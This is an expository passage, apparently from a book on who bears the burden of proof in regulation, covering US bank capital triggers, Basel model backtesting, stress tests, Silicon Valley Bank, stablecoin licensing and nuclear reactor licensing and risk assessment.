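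An applicant for deposit insurance has to satisfy the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) about its capital, its likely earnings, the character of its managers, and the risk it would bring to the insurance fund. The FDIC also considers whether the community needs the bank. The organisers submit a business plan with financial projections and normally have to start with enough capital to maintain unusually high capital ratios for three years. According to Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, the FDIC announced in August 2026 that it would aim to give conditional approval within 120 days and final approval within a further 12 months. If the agency misses these targets, the applicant still has to wait for approval before opening, as a nuclear operator would.

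Like the drug law of 1962, this system may keep out useful newcomers. Founders opened more than 100 new American banks a year from 1990 to 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich concluded that at least three-quarters of the drop would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were very low and demand for banking was weak.

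### Capital as a cushion

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. It is the owners' money, not a reserve of cash. When a borrower fails to repay, the loss reduces capital first, and depositors or their insurer lose money only after the capital is gone.

Take a bank with this balance sheet:

| What it owns | | How it pays for it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | $600 million | Deposits | $930 million |
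| Government bonds | $300 million | Capital | $70 million |
| Cash | $100 million | | |
| Total | $1,000 million | Total | $1,000 million |

Supervisors measure the cushion in two main ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by all assets, which gives 7%. The risk-based ratio divides capital by assets weighted for risk. Ordinary business loans count in full and American government bonds and cash count for nothing, so the ratio is 70/600, or 11.7%. (The actual rules have several risk-based ratios, which are all equal here because the bank's capital consists entirely of common shares.)

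The next table shows what happens as the bank loses money on its loans. The categories come from the rules for national banks in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

| Loan losses | Capital left | Leverage ratio | Risk-based ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | 7.0% | 11.7% | Well capitalized |
| $15 million | $55 million | 5.6% | 9.4% | Adequately capitalized |
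| $25 million | $45 million | 4.6% | 7.8% | Undercapitalized |
| $40 million | $30 million | 3.1% | 5.4% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| $52 million | $18 million | 1.9% | 3.3% | Critically undercapitalized |

A bank needs a total risk-based ratio of at least 10% and a leverage ratio of at least 5% to be well capitalized, and at least 8% and 4% to be adequately capitalized. It is significantly undercapitalized if its risk-based ratio is below 6% or its leverage ratio is below 3%. It falls into the lowest category when its tangible equity, here the same as capital, is 2% of total assets or less. The bank's worst ratio determines its category. After $25 million of losses, the bank's leverage ratio is still fine, but its risk-based ratio has fallen below 8%. In the bottom row, the bank could still repay every depositor and have $18 million left.

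### An if-then system written into law

In the 1980s supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many made riskier loans to win back their losses, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Supervisors had an incentive to delay closing banks, much as FDA reviewers have an incentive to delay approving good drugs. Closing a bank angers shareholders and local politicians right away, whereas the harm from leaving it open usually isn't visible until later.

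Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which leaves supervisors much less discretion. Its purpose, under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, is to resolve a bank's problems at the lowest long-term cost to the insurance fund. Each capital category works as a trigger, and the consequences get harsher as capital falls. AI companies later adopted the same if-then form for their voluntary commitments.

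No insured bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. After $25 million of losses, the example bank would have to file a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and the agency would normally have 60 days to rule on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the agency accepts the plan, the bank can't increase its total assets, open a branch, or enter a new line of business.

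After $40 million of losses the agency must take at least one of a list of steps that includes making the bank sell shares, forcing a merger and dismissing managers. The law presumes that the agency will require new capital or a merger, limit the interest rates the bank offers, and restrict its dealings with affiliates, unless the agency finds that these steps would not help. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without permission. A dismissed director can appeal, but has to prove that keeping the job would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

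The last and harshest trigger is critical undercapitalization. Within 90 days of a bank reaching it, the agency must appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it. The agency can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the agency documents why the alternative is better. That decision expires after 90 days unless the agency makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the quarter that starts 270 days after it first became so, the agency must appoint a receiver unless it shows, with the FDIC's agreement, that the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, is profitable or getting there, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they don't expect the bank to fail.

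So the burden of proof shifts as a bank's capital falls, from a supervisor who wants to close a healthy bank to one who wants to keep a bank open nine months after it hits the last trigger.

The system relies on numbers that banks report themselves. A bank's category normally changes when its quarterly report is due, when the OCC delivers an examination report, or when the OCC notifies it in writing. The bank must tell the OCC within 15 days of an event that might put it in a lower category. If a bank is in an unsafe condition, the OCC may treat it as one category worse, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The OCC can't use this power to move a bank into the bottom category.

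Supervisors could also bend the rule. In May 2008 the savings bank IndyMac was about to drop out of the well capitalized category, which would have restricted its use of deposits bought through brokers. A senior official let it count $18 million that its parent paid in May as if the money had arrived before 31 March. IndyMac failed in July. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the many bank failures after 2008 and found that prompt corrective action had not prevented heavy losses to the insurance fund. Most of the banks that hit the triggers later failed, because capital tends to fall only after loans have gone bad.

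### A graded burden for banks' own risk models

In the 1990s the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, began letting large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The danger was that a bank would use a model that understated its risk. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a test. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Over a year of about 250 trading days, supervisors count the breaches, the days when the actual loss exceeded the estimate.

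A sound model should produce two or three breaches a year, but may produce more by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of a given number of breaches can be calculated in the same way as for failures among the 120 houses with sealed pipes. The committee compared sound models, which cover 99% of days, with weak ones. A model that covers 97% of days produces three times as many breaches on average.

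| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier for capital | Chance a sound model has this many or more | Chance a 97% model has this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | about 0.03% | 22.1% |

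No single cut-off works well. Rejecting every model at five breaches would wrongly reject a sound one about one year in nine, while waiting for ten would miss a model with 97% coverage 78% of the time. So the committee assigned the burden of proof differently in each zone. The supervisor presumes that a model with up to four breaches is sound. If a model has ten or more, the supervisor presumes it is faulty and raises the multiplier by one, almost automatically.

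In the yellow zone, from five to nine breaches, the evidence doesn't clearly show whether the model is sound or faulty. The bank's capital requirement goes up unless the bank can show that the increase isn't warranted. The committee put the burden explicitly "on the bank to prove that their model is fundamentally sound". A bank might do this by testing each trading desk separately or by showing that some breaches came from trades made during the day, which the model doesn't cover.

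The size of the penalty comes from a rough calculation. Five breaches in 250 days means that losses stayed within the model's estimate on only 98% of days. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the estimate has to be about 1.14 times as large to reach 99%, which means raising the usual multiplier of 3 by about 0.4. The committee knew that real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, and it allowed for this when it chose the increments.

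The weak assumption is that breaches on different days are independent. UBS, the Swiss bank, reported 29 breaches in 2007, when mortgage markets turned, which would almost never happen with a sound model if days were independent. The committee had foreseen that a sudden change in markets could cause a cluster of breaches, and it allowed supervisors to take this into account in extraordinary cases. But the requirement for extra capital came after the losses had started, when capital was hardest to raise. The current Basel standards, published by the BIS, keep the three zones but rename yellow as amber.

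### 2008, stress tests and living wills

Washington Mutual, with $307 billion in assets, was the largest American bank ever to fail. Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in about ten days in September 2008, and its supervisor closed it. The bank still met the standard for well capitalized because its capital ratios did not yet reflect its coming mortgage losses.

Stress tests try to solve this by looking ahead. In early 2009 the US Federal Reserve and other agencies asked what would happen to the 19 largest bank companies if the recession got much worse. They estimated that the companies would lose about $600 billion more over two years in that case, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. A bank could have to raise more capital even if it was healthy on every current measure.

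From 2011 the Federal Reserve could use its stress tests to block a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan even though the bank had enough capital to get through the test scenario, because examiners weren't satisfied with how the bank forecast its own losses. Citigroup had, in effect, failed to prove that it understood its risks. The Federal Reserve stopped making this kind of objection for most banks in 2019. Since 2020 the test has instead set a buffer of extra capital for each bank, and a bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

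The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 also required large banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills, that show how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down others. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both find a plan not credible, the bank must submit a new one and show that it is credible. If the bank still fails to do so, the agencies can raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth, and can eventually order it to sell businesses.

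In August 2014 the FDIC found the plans of eleven large banks not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join in that finding. The agencies could not impose the legal penalties because both had to agree. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Four fixed the problems by December. Wells Fargo didn't, and the agencies barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying any non-bank company until it had an acceptable plan, which it produced the following spring.

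### New products without permission

A new bank needs permission to open, but for decades banks have usually been able to sell new financial products without permission. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, were the most important case. From 1974 an exchange that wanted to list a new futures contract had to show the federal regulator that the contract served an economic purpose. Since 2000 an exchange has been able to certify for itself that a contract follows the law and list it the next business day. The Act of Congress that made this change also left most privately traded derivatives unregulated and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

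One such product was the credit default swap. Suppose a bank lends an airline $10 million and pays another firm $100,000 a year to cover the loss if the airline defaults. For the bank, the contract works like insurance, but a hedge fund that has lent the airline nothing can buy the same contract as a bet. The insurance company AIG had sold this kind of protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it tied to mortgages. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered it an $85 billion loan to keep it from collapsing. AIG's insurance subsidiaries had licences, but nobody had to approve the swaps.

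To close this gap, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013) that firms be forbidden to sell a new financial product until a government agency had approved it. The main test would be whether people would use the product more for insurance than for gambling. If the answer was unclear, the agency could consider other effects, such as whether the product helps capital go where it is most useful. The main test comes from an old common law rule that lets people insure their own house but not a stranger's. Products already on the market would stay there, as existing drugs did in 1938 and existing chemicals in 1976.

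The proposal makes the firm prove something hard to know in advance. A drug company can give a pill to 500 patients and see who gets better. But a bank and a hedge fund can buy identical financial contracts, so the answer depends on who buys them, and the mix of buyers can change completely after approval. The agency could estimate the answer from similar products, or approve a product for a limited period and then look at the trading data.

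The Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argued that the proposal wouldn't have prevented the crisis, because hardly anyone understood the risk building up when subprime lending took off around 1998. This is a fair objection to a regulator that has to spot danger, but a weaker one to a regulator that can refuse a product until the seller has made a case for it. Sellers in 1998 might still have made a convincing case. Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for Financial Innovation*, agreed that some financial products need regulation or even a ban, but argued that Posner and Weyl had missed the dangerous ones. In later work he argued that the danger lay in short-term debt that lenders can pull at any moment. The oldest example is the bank deposit, which no product agency would have refused.

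### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits from technology start-ups and had put much of the money into long-term bonds with almost no risk of default. Exotic products had little to do with its failure in March 2023. At the end of 2022 the bank had $209 billion in assets, according to Europa Press' *La Fed concluye que debió detectar vulnerabilidades en Silicon Valley Bank*. Its leverage ratio was about 8%, above the 5% needed to count as well capitalized.

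Suppose the example bank's $300 million of government bonds pay 1.5% a year for ten years, and then interest rates rise until new bonds pay 4.5%. The old bonds are now worth about 76% of their face value, a loss of $71 million, which is slightly more than the bank's entire capital. But a bank that says it will keep its bonds until they mature can go on valuing them at the price it paid, and most banks are allowed to leave such losses out of regulatory capital even for bonds they might sell. The leverage ratio would still be 7.0% and the risk-based ratio 11.7%, so the bank would be far above every trigger in the 1991 law.

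The accounting makes some sense, because a bank that keeps its bonds for ten years gets all its money back. But keeping them depends on depositors leaving their money in the bank, and 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more, so regulators closed it on 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the limit.

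Supervisors can order a bank to fix unsafe practices at any time, so they could have acted without a capital trigger. Why they didn't is now a political dispute. In a Federal Reserve (2023) review overseen by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the reviewers blamed the bank's managers, supervisors who failed to see the problems or press the bank to fix them, and the lighter rules that the Federal Reserve had adopted for banks of that size in 2019. The review's *Key Takeaways* describes a policy of "increasing the burden of proof on supervisors" and reports that staff felt they had to collect more evidence than before.

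In September 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, presented the initial findings of an independent review by the consultancy Starling. According to The Tribune, the reviewers found that staff knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They attributed the delay to a long-standing culture in which staff worried about acting unless they were certain they were right. They did not blame the lighter rules or instructions from the previous leadership. Critics on the Senate Banking Committee have pointed out that Bowman voted for those rules, and that the inspector general's loss review gave the rules part of the blame. Barr had his own interest in the question, since he had taken over supervision eight months before the bank failed.

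The reviews disagree about why supervisors were cautious, but both found that staff wanted too much proof before acting. Supervisors who expected trouble for making a wrong accusation, but none for staying silent, raised the standard of proof themselves without any statute requiring it.

A more recent failure suggests that the triggers can still come very late. Regulators closed United Fidelity Bank of Indiana on 27 November 2026. Mint's *US regulators shut Indiana-based United Fidelity Bank* (2026) puts its assets at about $5.9 billion at the end of September and the expected cost to the insurance fund at $1.83 billion, or about 31% of assets. The FDIC did not give the reasons for the closure, so it isn't clear whether the assets were worth far less than reported. Whatever the cause, the 1991 law aims to close banks while they still have a little capital left, and a trigger at 2% of assets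 offered little protection against a loss of that size.

### How much capital is worth having

If triggers lag, the simplest remedy is to require banks to hold more equity, so that a late trigger does less harm. Banks may then charge more for loans, because shareholders want a higher return than depositors do.

In 2010, the Basel Committee estimated the long-term economic costs and benefits of stronger requirements for banks. It put the typical total cost of a banking crisis at 63% of one year's output, spread over many years. It also estimated that each extra percentage point on the risk-based capital ratio lowers output by about 0.09% a year. An extra point is therefore worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.09/63, or about 0.14 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one crisis every 700 years. The committee thought that an extra point on top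 of 2010 capital levels would cut the chance by many times that amount.

The result depends mainly on how long the damage from a crisis lasts. The committee's 63% is a middle estimate. If the economy recovers fully, the cost is nearer 19% of a year's output, and the extra point of capital has to prevent about one crisis every 200 years to be worthwhile. That is still fairly easy to meet, but each further point prevents fewer crises than the last, so at some level the cost exceeds the benefit.

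Economists disagree about how much capital banks should hold. Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish, at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2017 that the best level for American banks was between 13% and 26% of risk-weighted assets. A 2015 Bank of England study put it at 10% to 14%, partly because it assumed that living wills and similar reforms would make future crises rarer and less damaging. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), argue for 20% to 30% of total assets, which is far stricter because it isn't weighted for risk. They argue that capital is expensive mainly for the banks themselves, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return, and much of the remaining cost is the loss of a tax break on debt and of an implicit government guarantee. Higher requirements could also push lending towards non-bank firms that don't face these rules, though this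 effect is difficult to quantify.

### Lighter rules for large banks, 2025 to 2026

American regulators have been moving the other way. In 2023 Barr proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by roughly 20%, and the banks lobbied successfully to delay them. In March 2026 Bowman proposed replacements that would cut requirements by about 4.8%, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that October. Barr, still a member of the board, opposed the new plan as a risk to the financial system. Caroline Melear praised it in the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The rules were still not final in early December, but Bowman told a House committee that she expected to finish them soon, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*.

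The Federal Reserve finished its changes to the stress tests on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It must now ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any major change to its models. Banks had long complained that they couldn't challenge a secret test that set their capital requirements. But a bank that knows the test could arrange its business to pass it without becoming any safer in situations the test doesn't cover.

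The Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. Suppose a bank needs a 3% buffer one year and, after taking more risks, 5% the next. Under the old rule, its buffer would rise to 5%. Under the new rule, it will rise to 4%, and reach 5% only if the following year's result is just as bad. Averaging makes banks' requirements steadier but further delays a trigger that was already late.

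Hare and colleagues also report that the OCC and the FDIC have finalised standards for what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies' October 2025 proposal would have limited the term mainly to practices likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances. Supervisors at the two agencies would have to prove more before acting under such a definition, although both reviews of Silicon Valley Bank found that Federal Reserve staff had wanted too much proof.

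### Stablecoins and the regulator's silence

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. Holders can rush to redeem it, as depositors do in a bank run. Circle, the issuer of the second-largest stablecoin, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed, and its token briefly traded below 90 cents.

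The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, bans issuing payment stablecoins in the United States without approval. The OCC issued its final rule for the issuers it oversees in October 2026, and both the rule and the Act take effect on 18 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule* (2026), issuers must hold reserves worth at least as much as their outstanding coins and generally redeem them within two business days. They can't pay customers interest for holding the coins. The OCC had proposed to presume that certain payments through affiliates were disguised interest, which would have required issuers to prove otherwise. It dropped the presumption and will judge each arrangement on its facts.

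In its announcement, reprinted by Traders Magazine as *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026), the agency compared the Act with the national banking law of Lincoln's time, but the two laws handle entry quite differently. The Act's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires the regulator to consider the applicant's finances, its policy for redeeming coins, and its managers' competence and record, including any convictions for financial crime. The regulator may refuse only if it determines that the applicant's activities would be "unsafe or unsound". It must then explain the refusal in writing and advise the applicant how to fix the problems, and the applicant can ask for a hearing.

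A stablecoin issuer applying for a licence must supply the information, but the regulator must make the case for refusal, and the applicant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the regulator doesn't decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application, the law treats the application as approved. A proposed bank, by contrast, can't open if its regulator fails to act. Congress wrote a similar automatic approval rule for medicines in 1938, with a 60-day deadline that the FDA could extend to 180, and abolished it in 1962. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under that rule by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. A stablecoin regulator has less room to do this, because it must tell an applicant what is missing within 30 days, and once an application is substantially complete, it remains so unless circumstances change materially.

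## Nuclear power: the applicant must show safety first

Like the founders of a bank, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must wait for a licence, however long the regulator takes. Congress imposed similar rules on steamboats and medicines only after they had killed people. It imposed them on reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale US nuclear power station opened and twenty-five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

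### Why reactors started out forbidden

The first reactors made plutonium for bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed this ban on private reactors by letting electricity companies into the industry, so nobody had to persuade Congress to restrict a business that already had customers and investors.

Scientists also had a fair idea of how bad an accident could be. In 1950 government advisers under the physicist Edward Teller proposed an exclusion zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a large modern reactor of 3 million kilowatts, that is 17 miles. Utilities wanted to build closer to their customers, so they put their reactors inside strong buildings that would contain whatever escaped, and the government accepted shorter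 distances in return. Applicants were making these arguments before any power station had had such an accident.

Under section 182 of the 1954 Act, an applicant must give the agency enough information to find that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Until 1975 the agency was the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Congress then gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An applicant traditionally needs a permit to build the plant and later a licence to run it, but since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together.

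In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence yet to show that it could run safely. Trade unions sued. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the commission in 1961, because the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before operating it. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought that the millions spent by then would sway the commission towards the applicant. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'," he wrote. The reactor got its licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

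### What the applicant has to prove

The NRC's hearing rules give the burden of proof to "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. Neighbours who want to challenge a plant must first identify a specific fault in the application and support their claim with facts or an expert's opinion. The applicant then has to persuade the judges. The 2010 rules for spent-fuel storage hearings gave the applicant the "risk of non-persuasion" and required whoever asked for a hearing to show the need for one.

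In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate because the owner had not shown that its contractors' work met quality standards. The board did not find that the plant was dangerous, and it approved the plant that October after further inspections and another hearing. Such refusals are very rare, partly because applicants usually rework or withdraw weak applications first. But in January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up with a small reactor design, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

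The standard of proof is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, which neither Congress nor the NRC has defined numerically. Opponents of renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued that it should require 95% confidence that a corroded steel shell around the reactor was still thick enough. The NRC's commissioners rejected this in 2009, holding that reasonable assurance is based on technical judgement and compliance with the regulations. A federal appeals court upheld the renewal two years later.

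In practice, applicants show that a plant is safe mainly by showing that it complies with the NRC's regulations. In replies to public comments on a rule it adopted in 2026, the NRC explained that its regulations don't define adequate protection, but that it may presume a plant that complies with them provides at least that much. Applicants therefore know roughly what to prove, but a plant can comply with every regulation and still be exposed to a hazard that the regulations overlook.

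In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that let it weigh costs before ordering safety improvements at existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, sued. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the rule violated the Atomic Energy Act by letting the NRC consider economic costs. In a later opinion, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the same court explained that section 182 doesn't let the NRC consider costs when it decides what protection is adequate. In the formula B/(B + L), a larger benefit justifies accepting more risk, but a reactor must meet a minimum level of safety that doesn't depend on B. The NRC can compare costs and benefits only for safety beyond that minimum.

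### A ceiling on liability

In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident near a city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers such as General Electric were unwilling to go ahead while facing that much potential liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money to the private insurance and capped everyone's liability for an accident at the total of $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage.

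The liability cap weakened the threat of lawsuits, the reactive alternative to licensing, but that threat was already limited. A utility would have gone bankrupt long before it paid $7 billion, and damages beyond what it could pay gave it no further reason to prevent an accident, as with steamboat owners who had no money. The cap mattered more for the big manufacturers, which had far more to lose. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap and accepted a lower court's finding that Duke Power would probably not have built its reactors without it.

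Since 1966 the government has been able to make a company give up defences such as "we were not negligent" after a major release of radiation. This goes further than the steamboat law of 1838, which still let an owner win by proving care. But people who fall ill must still show that the radiation caused their illness. About 2,000 people sued after Three Mile Island, and a federal judge ruled against them in 1996 because their evidence did not show that they had received doses large enough to cause their cancers. An applicant for a licence must deal with the same scientific uncertainty in advance, at its own expense.

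Each American reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor owners must contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at roughly ten times that total. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the cap on liability at about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity. The estimate is small because the office assumed that large accidents are very rare, which is what an applicant has to prove.

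### Why operating experience is not enough

The NRC's working target is that a reactor should suffer core damage, in which its fuel overheats and starts to melt, less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. American plants had accumulated almost 4,000 by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). The 94 reactors now running would take some 320 years to produce 30,000.

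The American record also includes one accident at a large plant in 4,000 reactor-years, so the upper end of the 95% range is about 1 in 840 per reactor-year. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is 1 in 4,000, or about 1 in 6,700 if the three at Fukushima count as a single accident. Engineers in the West often leave out Chernobyl as well, because nobody there built reactors of that type without a full containment building. This is reasonable, but any operator can make its record look better by finding a good reason to exclude each failure.

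A new reactor design has no operating record. The sealant company could treat 300 houses and wait a year, but nobody can run 300 reactors of a new type for a century before deciding whether to allow the first.

### Calculating an accident from its parts

Engineers get around this by splitting the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something that goes wrong, list the equipment that should respond, and trace what happens if each item works or fails in a branching diagram called an event tree.

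In a simplified example, a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. It needs power to cool its fuel even after it shuts down. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the fuel until the batteries run out, but the pump fails 1 time in 10. Even if the pump works, the grid returns too late 1 time in 10.

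If the diesels fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. Suppose instead that a single cause, such as bad fuel or a flood, disables both 1 time in 200. The table shows how many times each path would occur in a million reactor-years.

| After the grid fails | Outcome | Diesels fail independently | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel starts | Safe | 49,980 | 49,730 |
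| Both fail, pump works, grid returns in time | Safe | 16 | 219 |
| Both fail, pump works, grid returns too late | Core damage | 1.8 | 24 |
| Both fail, pump fails | Core damage | 2.0 | 27 |

If the failures are independent, this plant suffers core damage about once in 260,000 years, but the shared cause raises that to about once in 19,500 years. A real assessment adds up many thousands of such paths.

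The advantage is that a company can test the parts. Only 150 starts without a failure are needed to show that a diesel generator fails less than 1 time in 50. But the shared cause made the result more than thirteen times worse, and shared causes are much harder to test. In 1975 an electrician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled several of a reactor's emergency systems at once. An assessment can also leave out a path to an accident because nobody thought of it, which makes the plant look safer than it is.

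### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Norman Rasmussen led the first full probabilistic assessment of reactor accident risk, which the NRC published in 1975. His team estimated that core damage would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and the report's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. An outside panel later praised the method but found that the report greatly understated its uncertainty and that the summary was misleading. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

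Two months later, a pump failure at Three Mile Island led a valve to stick open and let out cooling water. An indicator light made the operators think the valve had closed. They decided the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the fuel melted. Very little radiation reached the public. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the warning on.

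The accident damaged trust in the industry but increased trust in risk assessment. The regulations had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, because a plant that could survive this seemed able to survive anything smaller. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. In 1988 the NRC told the owners of every plant to search systematically for its weak points, and most used risk assessment to do so.

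In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for people who live near a plant. A reactor should add no more than a thousandth to their existing risks of dying in an accident or from cancer. Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals work out to 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. They are not licence conditions.

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and waves of around 14 metres hit a site designed for waves of about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the diesel generators and the electrical equipment, much like the flood in the right-hand column of the table. The owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but it asked for further study and put off building defences. Japanese risk assessments had mostly covered failures inside the plant, not tsunamis.

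Supporters of the method can fairly reply that an assessment that included tsunamis would have exposed the danger. But this means the method is better at ranking known weaknesses than at proving that the total risk is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC doesn't accept a low calculated risk as sufficient on its own. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, agrees that a risk figure supports a finding of adequate protection only in combination with other limits.

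### After the licence, the regulator must justify changes

Once a plant has its permit, the burden of proof shifts to the NRC when it wants changes. The NRC ordered many changes after Three Mile Island, and owners complained that they could not predict its next demands. GAO auditors recommended that managers approve new demands, which the NRC calls backfits, only when documented analyses showed a substantial increase in protection. After a court struck down its 1985 backfit rule, the NRC wrote a clearer one in 1988. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports that the same court upheld the new rule.

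The NRC must now show that a change would make a plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. It disregards costs only when it is ensuring adequate protection or making a plant comply with existing requirements or the operator's written commitments.

Suppose the NRC wants to require an extra pump at a plant with 20 years left to run. The pump would cut the chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 a year. Such an accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem (the dose multiplied by the number of people who receive it) and cause $9.6 billion of other damage. NRC guidance values each person-rem at $5,200, so the total loss would be $20 billion. The pump is worth 20 × $20 billion/100,000, or $4 million, before discounting. If it costs $15 million, the NRC can't require it.

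This protects a company that has spent billions in reliance on its licence, but it also makes the result depend on when the evidence arrives. If doubts about the pump had come up before the licence was issued, the applicant would have had to resolve them. Once the licence is issued, the NRC must prove its case, using a calculated probability that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready. It treated most of these measures as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider their cost. It also had owners recalculate the floods and earthquakes their sites might face. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made plants protect their emergency equipment against the new estimates. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement, and the majority relied on the backfit rule.

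### Britain: the operator keeps the burden

Britain passed its licensing law in 1959, two years after a fire in a military reactor at Windscale spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. Britain has fewer detailed design rules than the United States. The operator writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough for a stated use, and the regulator decides whether the argument is convincing. The operator must keep the case up to date and review it thoroughly about every ten years.

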